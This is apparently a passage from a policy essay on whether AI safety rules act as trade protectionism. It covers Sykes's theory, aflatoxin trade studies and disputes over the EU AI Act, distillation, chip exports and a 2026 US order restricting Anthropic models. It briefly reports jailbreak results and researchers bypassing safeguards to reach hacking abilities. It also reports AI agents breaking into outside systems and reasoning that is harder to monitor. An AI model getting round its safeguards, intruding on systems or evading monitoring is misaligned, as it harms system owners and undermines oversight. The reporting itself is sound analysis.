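Gomez and colleagues call these harms "standing conditions", meaning that they continue at a low level across large populations and have no clear beginning. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, researchers found severe potential for disempowerment (roughly, users losing their independent judgment) in fewer than one in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither figure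 shows that AI caused the problem. A rule that treated any such harm as an emergency would keep emergency measures in place indefinitely.

Their solution is borrowed from banking. Banks expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. AI companies could similarly report agreed measures of dependence or psychological harm, and governments would consult one another when a rate rose abnormally. This suits a narrow regime because a duty to report can cover slow harms while the power to block releases stays limited to the listed attacks. It can't start yet because companies measure different things, publish occasional snapshots instead of continuous data, and hold most of the evidence themselves. Governments would first have to agree on what to count.

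## How a safety rule comes to protect domestic firms

Even a narrow rule can favour domestic firms, depending on who may carry out the required tests, how long they take and what they cost. Writing about ordinary trade in *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade*, the legal scholar Alan Sykes (1999) argues that regulatory protectionism need not be deliberate, since officials may fail to notice how a rule affects trade. Someone judging a rule can therefore look at its effects and the alternatives without proving a motive.

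### Fixed costs

Suppose the audit in the sample rule costs 20 million dollars. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of 10 billion dollars, and 20% for one with 100 million. If the smaller developer normally keeps 15% of its revenue as profit, the audit turns a profit of 15 million into a loss of 5 million. A fixed cost therefore protects established firms from newcomers, and it protects domestic industry when the established firms are mostly domestic and the newcomers mostly foreign.

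A foreign company will usually compare the cost of complying with what it earns in the regulating country. A developer that earns 10 billion dollars worldwide and only 100 million in Canada could easily afford a Canadian audit but might decide that selling there is not worth the cost. The costs also add up across borders. If ten countries each require their own 20-million-dollar audit, a developer that sells in all ten pays 200 million dollars, while a rival that sells only at home pays 20 million.

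These figures alone don't prove protectionism. The burden depends on a firm's size, so a domestic start-up earning 100 million dollars also pays 20% of its revenue, and a foreign giant pays only 0.2%. A heavier burden on foreigners may also be unavoidable. Sykes gives the example of a country with strict limits on car exhaust, where foreign manufacturers may pay more per car to comply because they sell fewer cars there.

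A critic of the audit would therefore have to show that a cheaper measure, such as a preliminary screening test, would provide the same safety. In the ten-country example, the suspicious part is the nine repeat audits, which add little safety if they use the same method on the same model.

### Standards, testing and licences

Governments sometimes write a standard around what domestic firms already do. Sykes imagines regulators who require a type of airbag made only in their own country, although foreign types are cheaper and just as safe. He also discusses a real case, the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. American farmers used these hormones widely, so those who wanted to export to Europe had to track untreated animals, separate their carcasses at the packing house and supply documents to prove it. European farmers had no such costs, because they were already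 banned from using the hormones. Although the rule applied to everyone, it burdened mainly foreigners. An AI rule that required the security system domestic laboratories already have would have a similar effect. Drafters can reduce this risk by stating the result a model must achieve and leaving the method open.

Testing can favour domestic firms even if the standard is fair. In the early 1980s, Japanese makers of metal baseball bats could get approval for a factory once, while foreign makers had to submit each shipment for inspection. If the sample rule accepted only domestic auditors, a foreign developer might have to repeat an audit it had already passed. It might also have to give its model's parameters to an auditor with close ties to its competitors. A government can have good reason to distrust a foreign auditor, especially one that the developer chooses and pays, but accreditation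 can address this concern without excluding every foreign auditor.

A discretionary licence lets officials decide case by case, without fixed criteria. In August 2023, India announced that importers of laptops and tablets would need a licence. Officials cited security, but the notice set no security standard for laptops to meet, and the government was also paying manufacturers to build computers in India. After protests from companies and the US government, India postponed the plan and introduced a lighter authorisation scheme. Companies can't plan for an unexplained refusal the way they can budget for an audit, so some will stay out of the market even if officials would have approved them. Regulators need some discretion when a danger is too new to define, but they can still give reasons and allow appeals.

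Delaying foreign products can protect domestic firms as effectively as refusing them. In 1982, France made importers send all video recorders through Poitiers, an inland town with few customs officers, and imports slowed to a trickle. AI models also lose value during a delay. If a foreign model is four months ahead of its best domestic rival, a four-month queue that applies only to foreign models cancels the lead.

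Rules based on origin are the most obvious form of discrimination. Sykes's examples are banning a preservative only in imported food and requiring extra clinical trials for foreign medicines without any health reason. However, he notes that origin sometimes matters to safety, as when mad cow disease was largely confined to Britain and other countries could justify banning only British cattle. Origin is a poor guide to AI capabilities that a test can measure. A ban on open-weight models from one country would stop the original but might let in a copy slightly altered elsewhere.

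### Why a pointless rule wastes more than a tariff

Sykes argues that regulatory protectionism usually wastes more than a tariff that protects domestic firms equally well. He imagines a government that requires foreign suppliers to have someone sit on a flagpole and cluck like a chicken for one hour per unit sold. If that hour costs the supplier as much as a tariff would, prices and imports are the same either way. But a tariff raises money that the government can spend on something useful, while the clucking wastes an hour of someone's work.

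Suppose a country can buy a product from abroad for 100 dollars. At that price its people buy 2 million units a year, of which domestic firms make 600,000. A tariff of 20 dollars raises the price to 120 dollars. People then buy 1.8 million units, domestic firms make 800,000, and imports fall from 1.4 million to 1 million. The table compares this tariff with a pointless rule that costs foreign sellers 20 dollars a unit, assuming supply and demand change linearly with price.

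| Change from free trade, in millions of dollars a year | Tariff | Pointless rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | −38 | −38 |
| Domestic firms | +14 | +14 |
| Government | +20 | 0 |
| Total | −4 | −24 |

The tariff wastes 4 million dollars because some people give up buying the product and because domestic firms make 200,000 units at a higher cost than foreign firms would. The rule wastes the same 4 million plus the money spent on compliance:

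waste from the rule = waste from the tariff + compliance cost per unit × units imported.

Sykes makes two qualifications. The people who do the compliance work may earn more than they could elsewhere, and the difference is a gain to them. If they could earn only 15 dollars in another job, the rule wastes 19 million dollars instead of 24 million. Lobbyists may also waste resources competing for the tariff revenue, but they would have no reason to spend more than the 20 million dollars at stake.

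The comparison applies only to AI auditing that adds no safety, such as the nine repeat audits. An audit is also a fixed cost, whereas the flagpole rule adds a cost to every unit. A foreign developer that expects to make 50 million dollars in a country will pay 20 million for a pointless audit there. A developer that expects to make 10 million will stay away, so it wastes no money on the audit, but customers lose a product and the remaining firms face less competition.

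In Sykes's view, a government free to choose would rarely use regulation to protect its firms, because tariffs and subsidies protect them at less cost. But trade agreements cap many tariffs, so a government under pressure from its own industry may turn to regulation instead. Trading partners also find it harder to measure how much protection a regulation gives.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulation can also attract supporters who have no interest in protecting an industry. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle (1983) named the alliance between such supporters and those who profit from a rule after two groups that benefited from American restrictions on alcohol. According to an Independent Institute book review, Baptists supported Prohibition and Sunday-trading laws because they believed alcohol was evil, while bootleggers supported them because they earned more when legal sellers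 had to close. The two groups did not have to cooperate.

Yandle wrote the article while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection and competition agency. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he argued that industry and labour want protection from competition, new technology and losses. He thought a carefully written regulation can give them this protection while citizens believe it serves only the public interest.

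The European hormone ban fits the pattern fairly well. Consumers had been demanding action since around 1980, when hormone residues turned up in Italian baby food. The ban also spared European farmers some American competition when Europe was already storing surplus beef. Scientists who fear an engineered pandemic might support the sample rule alongside large laboratories that already have audit departments, much as DuPont, which hoped to sell substitutes, came to support the Montreal Protocol.

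*Regulatory Protectionism*, published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, argues that such alliances have become a common source of import barriers because international law now limits tariffs and quotas. But the theory explains why a rule wins support, not whether the rule is good. Seat-belt laws benefit seat-belt manufacturers and also save lives. Almost any regulation benefits some company, so finding a bootlegger proves little. Yandle himself called the theory crude in a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

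Someone who sincerely wants to prevent a pandemic cares whether an audit is reliable and has no reason to care about the auditor's nationality, but a domestic laboratory might care about it a great deal. If that laboratory lobbies for a clause that accepts only domestic auditors, the clause deserves suspicion even if the rest of the rule is sound.

### Aflatoxin: a forecast and a later check

The harm a safety standard does to foreign sellers is hard to predict. Aflatoxins are poisons made by moulds that grow on crops such as peanuts and maize, and they can cause liver cancer. Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001), in *A race to the top?*, used data on trade between nine African and 15 European countries from 1989 to 1998 to estimate the effect of a stricter aflatoxin limit that the European Union was planning. They predicted that, compared with the international standard, the new limit would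 prevent about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people and cut African exports to Europe of nuts, cereals and dried fruit by 64%, or 670 million dollars.

The EU then had about 380 million people, so by this estimate the stricter limit would have saved one life roughly every two years, at a cost of more than a billion dollars in lost exports per life. That trade-off looks poor, even though lost exports overstate the harm because African farmers could sell part of the crop elsewhere.

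Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not show what a government intended. A cautious government may accept a very high cost for a small benefit, especially when foreigners bear most of the cost. European farmers grow very few peanuts, so they had little to gain from keeping African peanuts out, though they do compete in cereals and dried fruit. The firms that gain from a rule may also be foreign. In a dissertation at Auburn University, Agyekum modelled a tighter EU limit on aflatoxin in peanuts and found that American and other exporters would lose while Chinese exporters would gain.

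The EU adopted common limits in 2002. *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (Xiong and Beghin, 2012) found no significant negative effect on African exports of groundnuts (peanuts). Their 2010 working paper, *Aflatoxin Redux*, covers trade from 1989 to 2006. It re-examines a separate groundnut study by Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh, so it does not directly test the 64% figure, which also covers other crops.

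Xiong and Beghin identify two problems in the earlier groundnut study. It used only one year's figure for each country's aflatoxin limit and assumed that the limit never changed, so it could not separate the effect of a strict limit from other lasting reasons for a country to buy few African groundnuts. If a country with a strict limit also happened to prefer American groundnuts, the study would have wrongly attributed its low imports from Africa to the limit. The study also left out cases in which two countries did not trade, which make up between 81% and 90% of the records in Xiong and Beghin's data, depending on the product. If a limit had stopped some exports completely, leaving these cases out would have hidden the damage.

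When Xiong and Beghin applied the older approach to their longer data, a 10% stricter limit seemed to cut exports of edible groundnuts and groundnut oil by nearly 10%. The effect disappeared once they allowed for other differences between importing countries. They made 36 estimates, using several statistical methods, three groundnut products and two measures of African supply. Four estimates, all for groundnut oil, showed the limit reducing trade, and two, both for edible groundnuts, showed it increasing trade. All six came from two related methods whose results the economists considered implausibly extreme.

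They think the most likely explanation is that problems with farming and storage in Africa held back exports more than the European limit did. Some shipments exceeded even the looser international limit. The change was also smaller than it might seem, because European countries already had their own limits for the most toxic compound in edible groundnuts, ranging from 1 to 25 parts per billion. The common limit of 2 was stricter than most of these but looser than a few.

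Comparing trade before and after a change gives better evidence of its effect than a forecast, but it can't show intent. A government may try to protect its farmers and fail, or shut out foreign farmers by accident. A lack of significant results also doesn't prove the effect was zero, and an average across nine countries may hide serious losses for particular exporters. To check the sample rule in a similar way, researchers would need to know which developers sold in the country before the rule took effect, and which of them later applied, passed or withdrew.

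### Whether new rules replace tariffs

If governments use regulation as a substitute for tariffs, new technical rules should tend to appear after tariff cuts. Beverelli, Boffa and Keck (2014), in *Trade Policy Substitution*, tested this using governments' complaints about one another's rules to two World Trade Organization committees. One committee covers food safety and animal and plant health, and the other covers technical rules for products in general. Complaints are a better measure than a count of regulations because some regulations make trade easier, while a complaint means at least one exporting country believes a rule hurts it.

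Beverelli and colleagues asked whether a tariff cut in a country and sector made a later complaint more likely. They counted only complaints about new measures, since a rule introduced after a tariff cut is unlikely to have caused the cut. They also compared each sector in each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences, such as a country's strictness about food, would not distort the result.

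After tariff cuts, complaints about food safety and animal and plant health rules did become more likely, whether the country with the rule was rich or developing. Complaints about other technical rules became more likely only when that country was rich. Their theory may explain the difference. Suppose a country removes a 20-dollar tariff and adopts a standard that costs domestic firms 5 dollars a unit and foreign firms 15. The standard gives domestic firms back a 10-dollar advantage, half of what they lost. They would oppose the standard if it cost them more than their foreign rivals. Firms in rich countries can often meet product standards more cheaply, so they have more to gain.

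The same pattern could arise without protectionist intent. Lower tariffs bring in more goods, some of them unsafe, and the public may then demand stricter rules. Beverelli and colleagues acknowledge both explanations. Exporters may also complain more after a tariff cut because they are selling more and have more to lose. The study can therefore show that new barriers tend to follow tariff cuts, but not why a government adopted any particular one.

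Other studies mostly find that technical rules and similar barriers replace tariffs. *Are nontariff measures and tariffs substitutes?* covers 70 economies and 4,949 products from 2003 to 2015. It finds this substitution in both richer and poorer countries, but not in agriculture in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Beverelli and colleagues cite an earlier study of Colombia's trade reforms between 1985 and 1994, which found that tariffs and other barriers tended to rise and fall together.

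*Trade Policies Mix and Match* (2024), a World Bank working paper, gives a reason not to take the pattern as proof of protectionism. It finds more substitution for products whose use harms people other than the buyer. A government that cared only about its citizens' welfare would have good reason to regulate those products more strictly as tariffs fell and imports grew. The paper also finds more substitution when the exporting country is poor. This is worrying whatever the motive, because firms in poor countries often have the most trouble meeting a costly standard.

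Trade disputes are also a poor guide to how often governments neglect safety, although they can reveal excessive regulation. Staiger and Sykes (2009) point out in *International Trade and Domestic Regulation* that WTO disputes centre on rules that are supposedly too strict, even though economic models had suggested that governments might compete by weakening their rules. Exporters rarely have a reason to complain that a foreign market is too easy to enter.

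The research on tariffs applies to AI only indirectly, because governments rarely charge tariffs on software delivered online, and so there is usually no tariff for a new AI rule to replace. But without tariffs, a government that wants to shelter its AI developers has to rely mainly on regulation and subsidies, so the temptation Sykes describes may be at least as strong for AI as for beef.

### Signs of protective effect

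A safety rule has a protective effect if it raises foreign firms' costs more than domestic firms' costs, but that alone doesn't make it protectionist. The table lists signs of protective effect and of protectionism, roughly from strongest to weakest. Discrimination comes first because Sykes regards it as powerful evidence of a protectionist motive. Lobbying and timing come last because they also often accompany rules made in good faith. A single sign with a good explanation means little, but a government should have to justify a rule that shows several.

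Sykes (2017), in *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade*, argues that comparing how strictly a government treats similar risks in different industries, such as beef and pork, is largely unhelpful for identifying protectionism, so the list leaves that comparison out. A government may be strict about AI and lax about laboratory equipment simply because AI has had more public attention.

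| Sign | What to check in the sample rule | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign sellers face extra demands | Do domestic models with the same abilities need the same audit? | The danger exists only in certain places, as with British cattle |
| A milder measure would be as safe | Could a screening test or an existing foreign audit replace a new audit? | The milder measure is too easy to cheat |
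| Only domestic bodies may test | Can a competent foreign auditor get accreditation? | Foreign auditors are not independent |
| The standard copies domestic practice | Does the rule prescribe a method that only domestic laboratories use? | No other method works yet |
| Officials can refuse without reasons | Are there published criteria and a right of appeal? | The danger is too new to define fully |
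| Foreign applicants wait longer | How long does approval take for similar domestic and foreign models? | Foreign applications are incomplete or harder to check |
| The government has no risk assessment | What evidence links the covered models to the listed attacks? | It is acting in an emergency |
| Costs fall mostly on foreign firms | What share of local sales does the audit cost each developer? | Foreign firms happen to be smaller or sell less there |
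| Domestic rivals lobbied for the rule | Which clauses did they ask for, and do those clauses add any safety? | They know the technology best |
| The rule follows a foreign success | Did the government act only after a foreign model became popular? | More people using the model increased the risk |

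## Judging the AI disputes: safety measure or protection

Five questions help judge whether a measure serves safety or protects domestic firms. What risk do its supporters claim? How good is their evidence? Who bears the cost? Does the measure treat equivalent domestic products the same way? Would a narrower measure have worked? The table gives short answers for four disputes and splits the American measures against China into three because the answers differ.

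| Measure | Claimed risk | Who mainly pays | Equal domestic products | Narrower measure | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for large models | Large-scale harm in the EU | American and Chinese developers | Same duties | A shorter list of harms | Safety |
| European technical standards | Unsafe AI products | Firms without a European base | Same standards, but outsiders have no vote | Acceptance of equivalent standards | Undecided |
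| US limits on Chinese open-weight models | Misuse, data leaks | Chinese developers, American users | American open-weight models have the same weakness | One test for all open-weight models | Protection, if origin alone decides |
| US action against distillation | Copied abilities without safeguards | Chinese developers | Depends on whether American copying counts | A ban on fraudulent access | Mostly commercial |
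| US chip export limits | Chinese military use | Chinese buyers, Nvidia | American buyers are free to buy | Checks on how buyers use chips | Denial, partly for security |
| US order of June 2026 | Foreign military intelligence | All users of the models | Similar models stayed on sale, according to Anthropic | Limits on listed countries | Real concern, excessive scope |
| Laboratories' calls for a slower frontier | Loss of control, misuse | Depends on the design | Depends on whether the leaders slow down too | Tests set by governments | Undecided |

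### The EU AI Act and European standards

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements, publishes an annual list of foreign trade barriers. USTR (2026) released the latest edition on 31 March. In *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, Melinda St. Louis (2026) writes that it again includes the EU's AI Act, along with AI policies from five other jurisdictions, including Japan's subsidies for domestic AI infrastructure and purchasing rules in South Korea and Ecuador. St. Louis works for the consumer group Public Citizen and opposes the list.

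Such a list can be sorted using a distinction from the trade scholar Susan Aaronson. In *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024), she separates policies that advance a country's own AI from policies that hamper foreign AI, whether or not the government intends the harm. She calls only the second kind "AI nationalism". A Japanese subsidy may give local firms an advantage, but an American company can still sell its model in Japan. The AI Act deserves closer attention because it can stop a sale.

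The Act's duties for large models address a broad set of harms within the EU, and the evidence for the worst of these still mixes tests and forecasts. American companies bear much of the cost because they make many of the models above the compute threshold. President Trump sees discrimination in Europe's digital rules generally, claiming that foreign digital taxes and market rules "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" while giving China's largest companies "a complete pass" (quoted by ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, 2026).

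The second half of that claim is wrong about Europe. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok 530 million euros, mainly for sending European users' data to China. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, is also subject to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Briefly's *Bursting AI bubble may be EU's "secret weapon" in clash with Trump* quotes the EU's reply that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies operating in the EU".

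The French developer Mistral AI is a good test of that reply because, on the protectionist reading, the Act was written for its benefit. Mistral faces the same threshold and duties as its American rivals. It lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and in July 2025 its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause, which would be surprising if the law were meant to protect it. This doesn't prove that the burden is equal, since fixed costs weigh more on a smaller firm and Mistral may simply have objected to its own compliance costs.

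Most of the tariff threats concern European laws other than the AI Act. On 24 July 2026, Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices. According to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, he was responding to fines on American technology companies, including a new 890 million euro fine on Google over its app store and search engine. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until 2 August. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) also bases its argument on the Digital Markets Act. In November, SBS News' *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토*, citing Politico, reported that the US Trade Representative was still preparing investigations into digital rules in the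 EU, South Korea and Australia.

An earlier threat involved AI more directly. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* describes a December 2025 post in which USTR raised the possibility of fees or restrictions on foreign services. USTR named Mistral among the European companies that have long enjoyed free access to the American market. Restrictions on Mistral would punish a company that also has to obey the AI Act.

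Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, has a better argument. He said the July 2025 trade agreement contains language against discrimination toward American digital companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). But to use that language against the AI Act, he would need to show that the Act treats a similar European company better, and Mistral's position suggests that it doesn't.

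The complaint about technical standards is stronger. The EU asks its own standards bodies to turn the AI Act's general requirements into detailed technical ones. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover, while companies that use another method have to prove compliance themselves. Since a 2022 reform, only national standards bodies from the EU and a few associated countries may vote on standards that the Commission requests. An American company can join the drafting through a European subsidiary, but without one it has little influence.

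ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, makes a similar complaint about Europe's draft cybersecurity certification. It says local-presence requirements would in effect set a quota of zero for some foreign suppliers. If so, they would fail the test of equal treatment, unless the EU could show that foreign control of a supplier is itself the danger. The fear that another government could demand data the supplier holds may justify such a condition for military files, but probably not for a city's parking records.

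European drafters have a safety reason for not adopting every international standard. The Commission's Joint Research Centre argued in 2024 that existing international standards on AI risk concentrate on risks to the organisation using a system, while the Act protects the people the system affects. A narrower policy would accept the parts of foreign standards that already give the same protection. The evidence suggests that the Act's duties for large models are safety and consumer law, though they fall heavily on foreign companies. It doesn't settle whether the standards are protectionist, but a documented case in which Europe rejected an equally protective foreign method would support that reading.

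### Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, which cites Axios. The danger they point to is real, since people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Catherine Flick, who studies technology ethics at the University of Staffordshire, points out that removing them adds no new ability, but the model will answer questions it previously refused.

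American officials also have some evidence about Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examined several DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

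This result matters most when an ordinary user, or a company building a product, uses the model without modifying it. A determined attacker can also remove the refusals from American open-weight models, such as the ones OpenAI released in August 2025. A high compliance rate is also weak evidence of how much the answers would help an attacker. A safety rule for open-weight models would therefore require every model to be tested for dangerous abilities after an attempt to remove its safeguards. A rule against Chinese models alone would leave much of the danger in place and remove a cheap competitor.

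Some restrictions address a different risk. Texas, for example, barred DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, partly because the app could send officials' data to China. That worry is sensible for an app that runs on Chinese servers, but it applies much less to a copy of the model running on a server in Dallas, which need not send anything to China. A narrow rule would cover the online service and leave local copies to ordinary security checks.

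American developers stand to gain from a wider ban. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that influential people in American AI portray open models as inherently less secure. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, thinks closing the market completely to AI from China or elsewhere would be the wrong approach. Neither denies the risk, and it is possible to accept the risk and still object to a ban based on nationality.

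### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can be cheap. In 2023, researchers at Stanford built a small model called Alpaca for less than 600 dollars by training it on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

The dispute is over training a model on another company's model outputs without permission, a form of distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with its outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both accusers have a commercial interest, but an outside auditor could check account records.

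The American companies argue that copying is a safety risk because a copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. This could happen, but it could also happen with authorised copies. A rule aimed only at safety would require tests of any distilled model above some level of ability, including an American developer's smaller version of its own product. A rule that only punishes copying by Chinese firms looks more like a way to protect a business asset. That can be a legitimate aim, but governments should then defend the rule on those grounds.

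China now replies that banning distillation is an unfair trade practice and proof that the United States wants technological hegemony, according to the Trivium China Podcast. This argument is strongest against a government ban that applies to one country. It is weak against a company's contract terms if they forbid all rivals, including American ones, to train competing models on its outputs. It is weakest against the punishment of fake accounts, because obtaining a service by fraud is not normal trade. A ban on fraudulent access by users of any nationality would address much of the complaint without making distillation itself an offence.

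### Chip exports

The United States introduced broad limits on selling advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, saying that China could use them to modernise its armed forces and develop weapons. The purpose is national security in the ordinary sense, and only partly protection against global catastrophe. The limits may reduce the number of developers able to train a dangerous model, but they do not make models trained in the United States safer.

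The limits mostly hurt Chinese developers, along with Nvidia and other American suppliers that lose sales, so protecting the chip industry is an unlikely motive. American AI laboratories gain, however, because their Chinese rivals have less computing power. Tom's Hardware writes that OpenAI reportedly now supports a bipartisan effort in Congress to tighten the limits.

The terms of the licences weaken the security argument. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The payment doesn't make the chip less useful to an army. Officials could still say that the H200 is old enough to sell safely, but then the fee is a separate benefit that has nothing to do with safety. Washington still withholds the most advanced chips at a cost to American firms, which is better evidence of a security purpose.

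A narrower measure would check who uses the chips and for what. But inspectors would need regular access to Chinese data centres, which Beijing would be unlikely to grant, and computing work can move between civilian and military projects in minutes. The evidence therefore supports the view that denying China the chips had a security purpose, though it can't show how much the benefit to American laboratories also influenced the decision.

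Such restrictions have become much more common. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* finds that quantitative restrictions on AI-related goods, including export and import bans, quotas and some licence requirements, rose from 130 in 2012 to nearly 500 in 2024. The count covers goods such as chips and raw materials, so it leaves out most disputes about models. It also gives a narrow licence the same weight as a sweeping ban, and it doesn't show how many of the restrictions had a good reason.

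### The order on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Three days later, the US Commerce Department restricted both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more closely held model. In a letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before sending either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied "until further notice" and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

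The rule targeted foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the controls: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald cites an export-control expert who said the department had never before used the power over emerging technologies.

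The method was also new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software did not count as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress called the order "a significant new application" of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

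The evidence behind the order is disputed. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, says an American company told officials about researchers who had bypassed a model's safeguards and reached its unrestricted hacking abilities, which reportedly included finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic gives a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It says the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, can find without any bypass. It also says the government had given it only verbal evidence.

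Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. It also admits that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a broader one eventually. But a tester could easily check its claim about GPT-5.5 by giving both models the same code, without a bypass for GPT-5.5, and comparing the flaws they find. If GPT-5.5 does as well, the demonstration showed no extra danger from Fable 5, and the order left out an equally capable American product. If Fable 5 finds serious flaws that GPT-5.5 misses, the government had a stronger case than Anthropic acknowledged.

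Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, lists other explanations that have circulated in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. One is that Anthropic reportedly shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Another is Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Froman doubts that the public will ever learn which of these was decisive. The order does not fit protectionism well, because it took a leading American product off the market. It could have benefited other American laboratories, but there is no public evidence that the government intended this.

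### The easing of the order and its effect on allies

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter kept the licence requirement for Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, as a short-term step.

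The second letter makes the first harder to defend. A French engineer at a listed American power company could now use Mythos 5, but a French power company still could not. Officials had evidently decided they could manage the risk of foreign staff through their employers. By the same reasoning, an allied company with good security might have qualified.

Allies lost defensive tools in the meantime. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden withdrawal stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Froman thinks foreign users must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and slightly less advanced alternatives, either domestic models or open-weight ones, which are largely Chinese. Aaronson warned in 2024 that restrictive AI policies could alienate allies and lead them to adopt similar policies.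 The order gave them a concrete reason to do that, but it will take years to see whether they will.

Several narrower measures were available. The department could have limited the order to military intelligence services and the countries it was worried about. Anthropic could have blocked accounts in those countries while it fixed the bypass, though some users would have hidden their location. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a general control based on technical features, to show all developers which abilities worry the government. Such a control would also have applied the same rules to equally capable models.

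Other government agencies did not review the order. S&P Global (2026), which describes the controls as temporary, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that no such review was necessary. A wider review might have caught the problem with allies or the lack of a workable way to separate users by nationality. It would also have taken time, which matters if attackers already have a working method.

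The evidence best supports the view that the government had a plausible security concern but chose a much broader measure than the concern required. The quarrel with Anthropic may have made officials more willing to act. Internal records from before 12 June could settle that question, especially if they show whether officials considered similar limits on other developers' models.

### The laboratories' calls for a slower frontier

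In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that American laboratories slow their work so that safeguards can keep up, and that regulators step in. China Daily attacked the proposal. According to the Trivium China Podcast, Chinese diplomats also rejected a coordinated slowdown, and Global Times questioned Amodei's motives. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, discussed the existential risks in an essay and indirectly criticised American laboratories as hypocritical. He seems to accept the danger while distrusting the people who warn about it.

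Von Thun's commercial case for distrust is that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums, may soon sell shares to the public, and have little to stop customers leaving for cheaper open-weight models. Loke calls the proposal's timing "very suspicious", although she believes the companies have both safety and commercial concerns.

Some of the evidence for the safety concern holds whether or not the people raising it are sincere. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports mixed results from the company's tests of GPT-6 Astra. In one computer-use test, the share of misaligned outcomes (cases in which the model acted against its instructions or limits) fell to 3.4%, from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A company that only wanted to advertise its product would have little reason to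 publish the second result, though a cynic could answer that it helps sales by making the model seem powerful.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* notes that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Giving up sales is better evidence that the company is sincere about safety than an essay is, though restricting access to a model can also attract publicity.

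The design of a proposed slowdown is better evidence of motive than the call for one. Suppose American laboratories are four months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If only the Americans stop for four months, they lose the whole lead, so self-interest is a poor explanation for such a proposal. If everyone stops, the Americans keep their lead and every laboratory saves on training costs. If the rules restrict only Chinese developers, the lead grows. Commercial interest therefore explains OpenAI's reported support for tighter chip limits better than it explains Amodei's call for American laboratories to slow themselves down.

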